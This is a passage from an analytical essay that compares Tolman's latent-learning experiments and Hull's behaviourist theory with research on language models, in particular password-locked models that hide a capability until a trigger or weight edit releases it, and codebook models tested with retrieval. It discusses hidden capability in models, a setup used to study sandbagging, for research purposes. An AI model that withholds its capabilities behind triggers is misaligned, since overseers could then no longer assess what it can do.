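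Lampinen and colleagues tested retrieval by putting relevant training documents before the test question, mixed with irrelevant ones in most of the tasks. Accuracy became high on the codebooks and reversed facts. In the maze it improved but stayed far from perfect. The models also had to learn how to use the retrieved documents. Without training examples that contained both a fact and its use, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on codebooks.

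The codebook models differ from password-locked ones. A locked model has practised the whole skill, and the lock hides it. The codebook models had stored the codebook but had never practised using it, so restoring some hidden behaviour wouldn't necessarily help. They might still possess the capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. If a prompt asked a model to write out the codebook before encoding the message, the codebook would come from the model's own weights, not from the prompt. If the model then encoded the message correctly, it would count as having had the capability all along.

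Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes use what they have learned in ways they weren't trained to. In one of their own tests, a model answered reversed questions fairly well when similar things in the data had similar properties, which gave it another way to find the answer. They also cite a 2023 study in which models combined facts from separate documents, though success rates in such studies are usually low. Their retrieval system always received a relevant document, while a real system would have to find it. Still, their results make "latent learning" a misleading name for what a password-locked model does, because Tolman's rats used what they knew for a purpose nobody had trained them for, and the networks in these tests mostly failed to do that.

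### The behaviourist reply

Textbooks often present the maze experiment as a defeat for behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour by its links to stimuli and rewards. Ormrod (2008), for example, thinks it casts doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that rewards strengthen the responses they follow. In *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and argued that it is an error to say the experiments prove unequivocally that learning doesn't need reinforcement, or that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results.

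Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, two leading behaviourists, explained behaviour by quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes, Hull tied each of these to observable events. In his later theory they multiply, roughly as follows:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose the unfed rats have a habit strength of 0.8 for the correct turns, a drive of 1, and an incentive of 0.1. Their tendency to make those turns is the product of the three, 0.08. If one meal raises the incentive to 0.9, the tendency jumps to 0.72, although the habit hasn't changed. The rats could therefore improve suddenly without a map of the maze or any store of knowledge apart from the tendencies themselves.

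This leaves open how the habit formed before there was any food. It may have formed because dead ends waste effort, or because rats find being lifted out of the goal box rewarding. The slight improvement of the rats that never found food fits either explanation.

Experiments on networks can't show what happened inside a rat, but they can help us judge whether we need the idea of stored, unexpressed learning at all. Much of the evidence fits a behaviourist account that does without it. On that account, a password-locked model has two habits, each controlled by its own stimulus. Le and colleagues' graft resembles Hull's formula in that changing one number releases an existing tendency. The codebook models also seem closer to habit learners than to Tolman's rats, because what they learned remained tied to the kind of document in which they learned it.

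However, some locked models gave the same letter for every question until a fixed edit made them answer correctly. Describing such a model requires referring to something inside it, as well as to its visible responses. That counts against treating learning as only a change in behaviour, but Hull's theory already included quantities that one can't observe directly.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean is harder for a behaviourist to explain, because two models with nearly identical response tendencies learned the language at very different speeds. A follower of Hull could say that earlier training left the faster model with another tendency, a readiness to relearn, but only by widening "tendency" to include anything the weights might lead a model to do after further training. A tendency in that sense is hard to distinguish from a stored capability.
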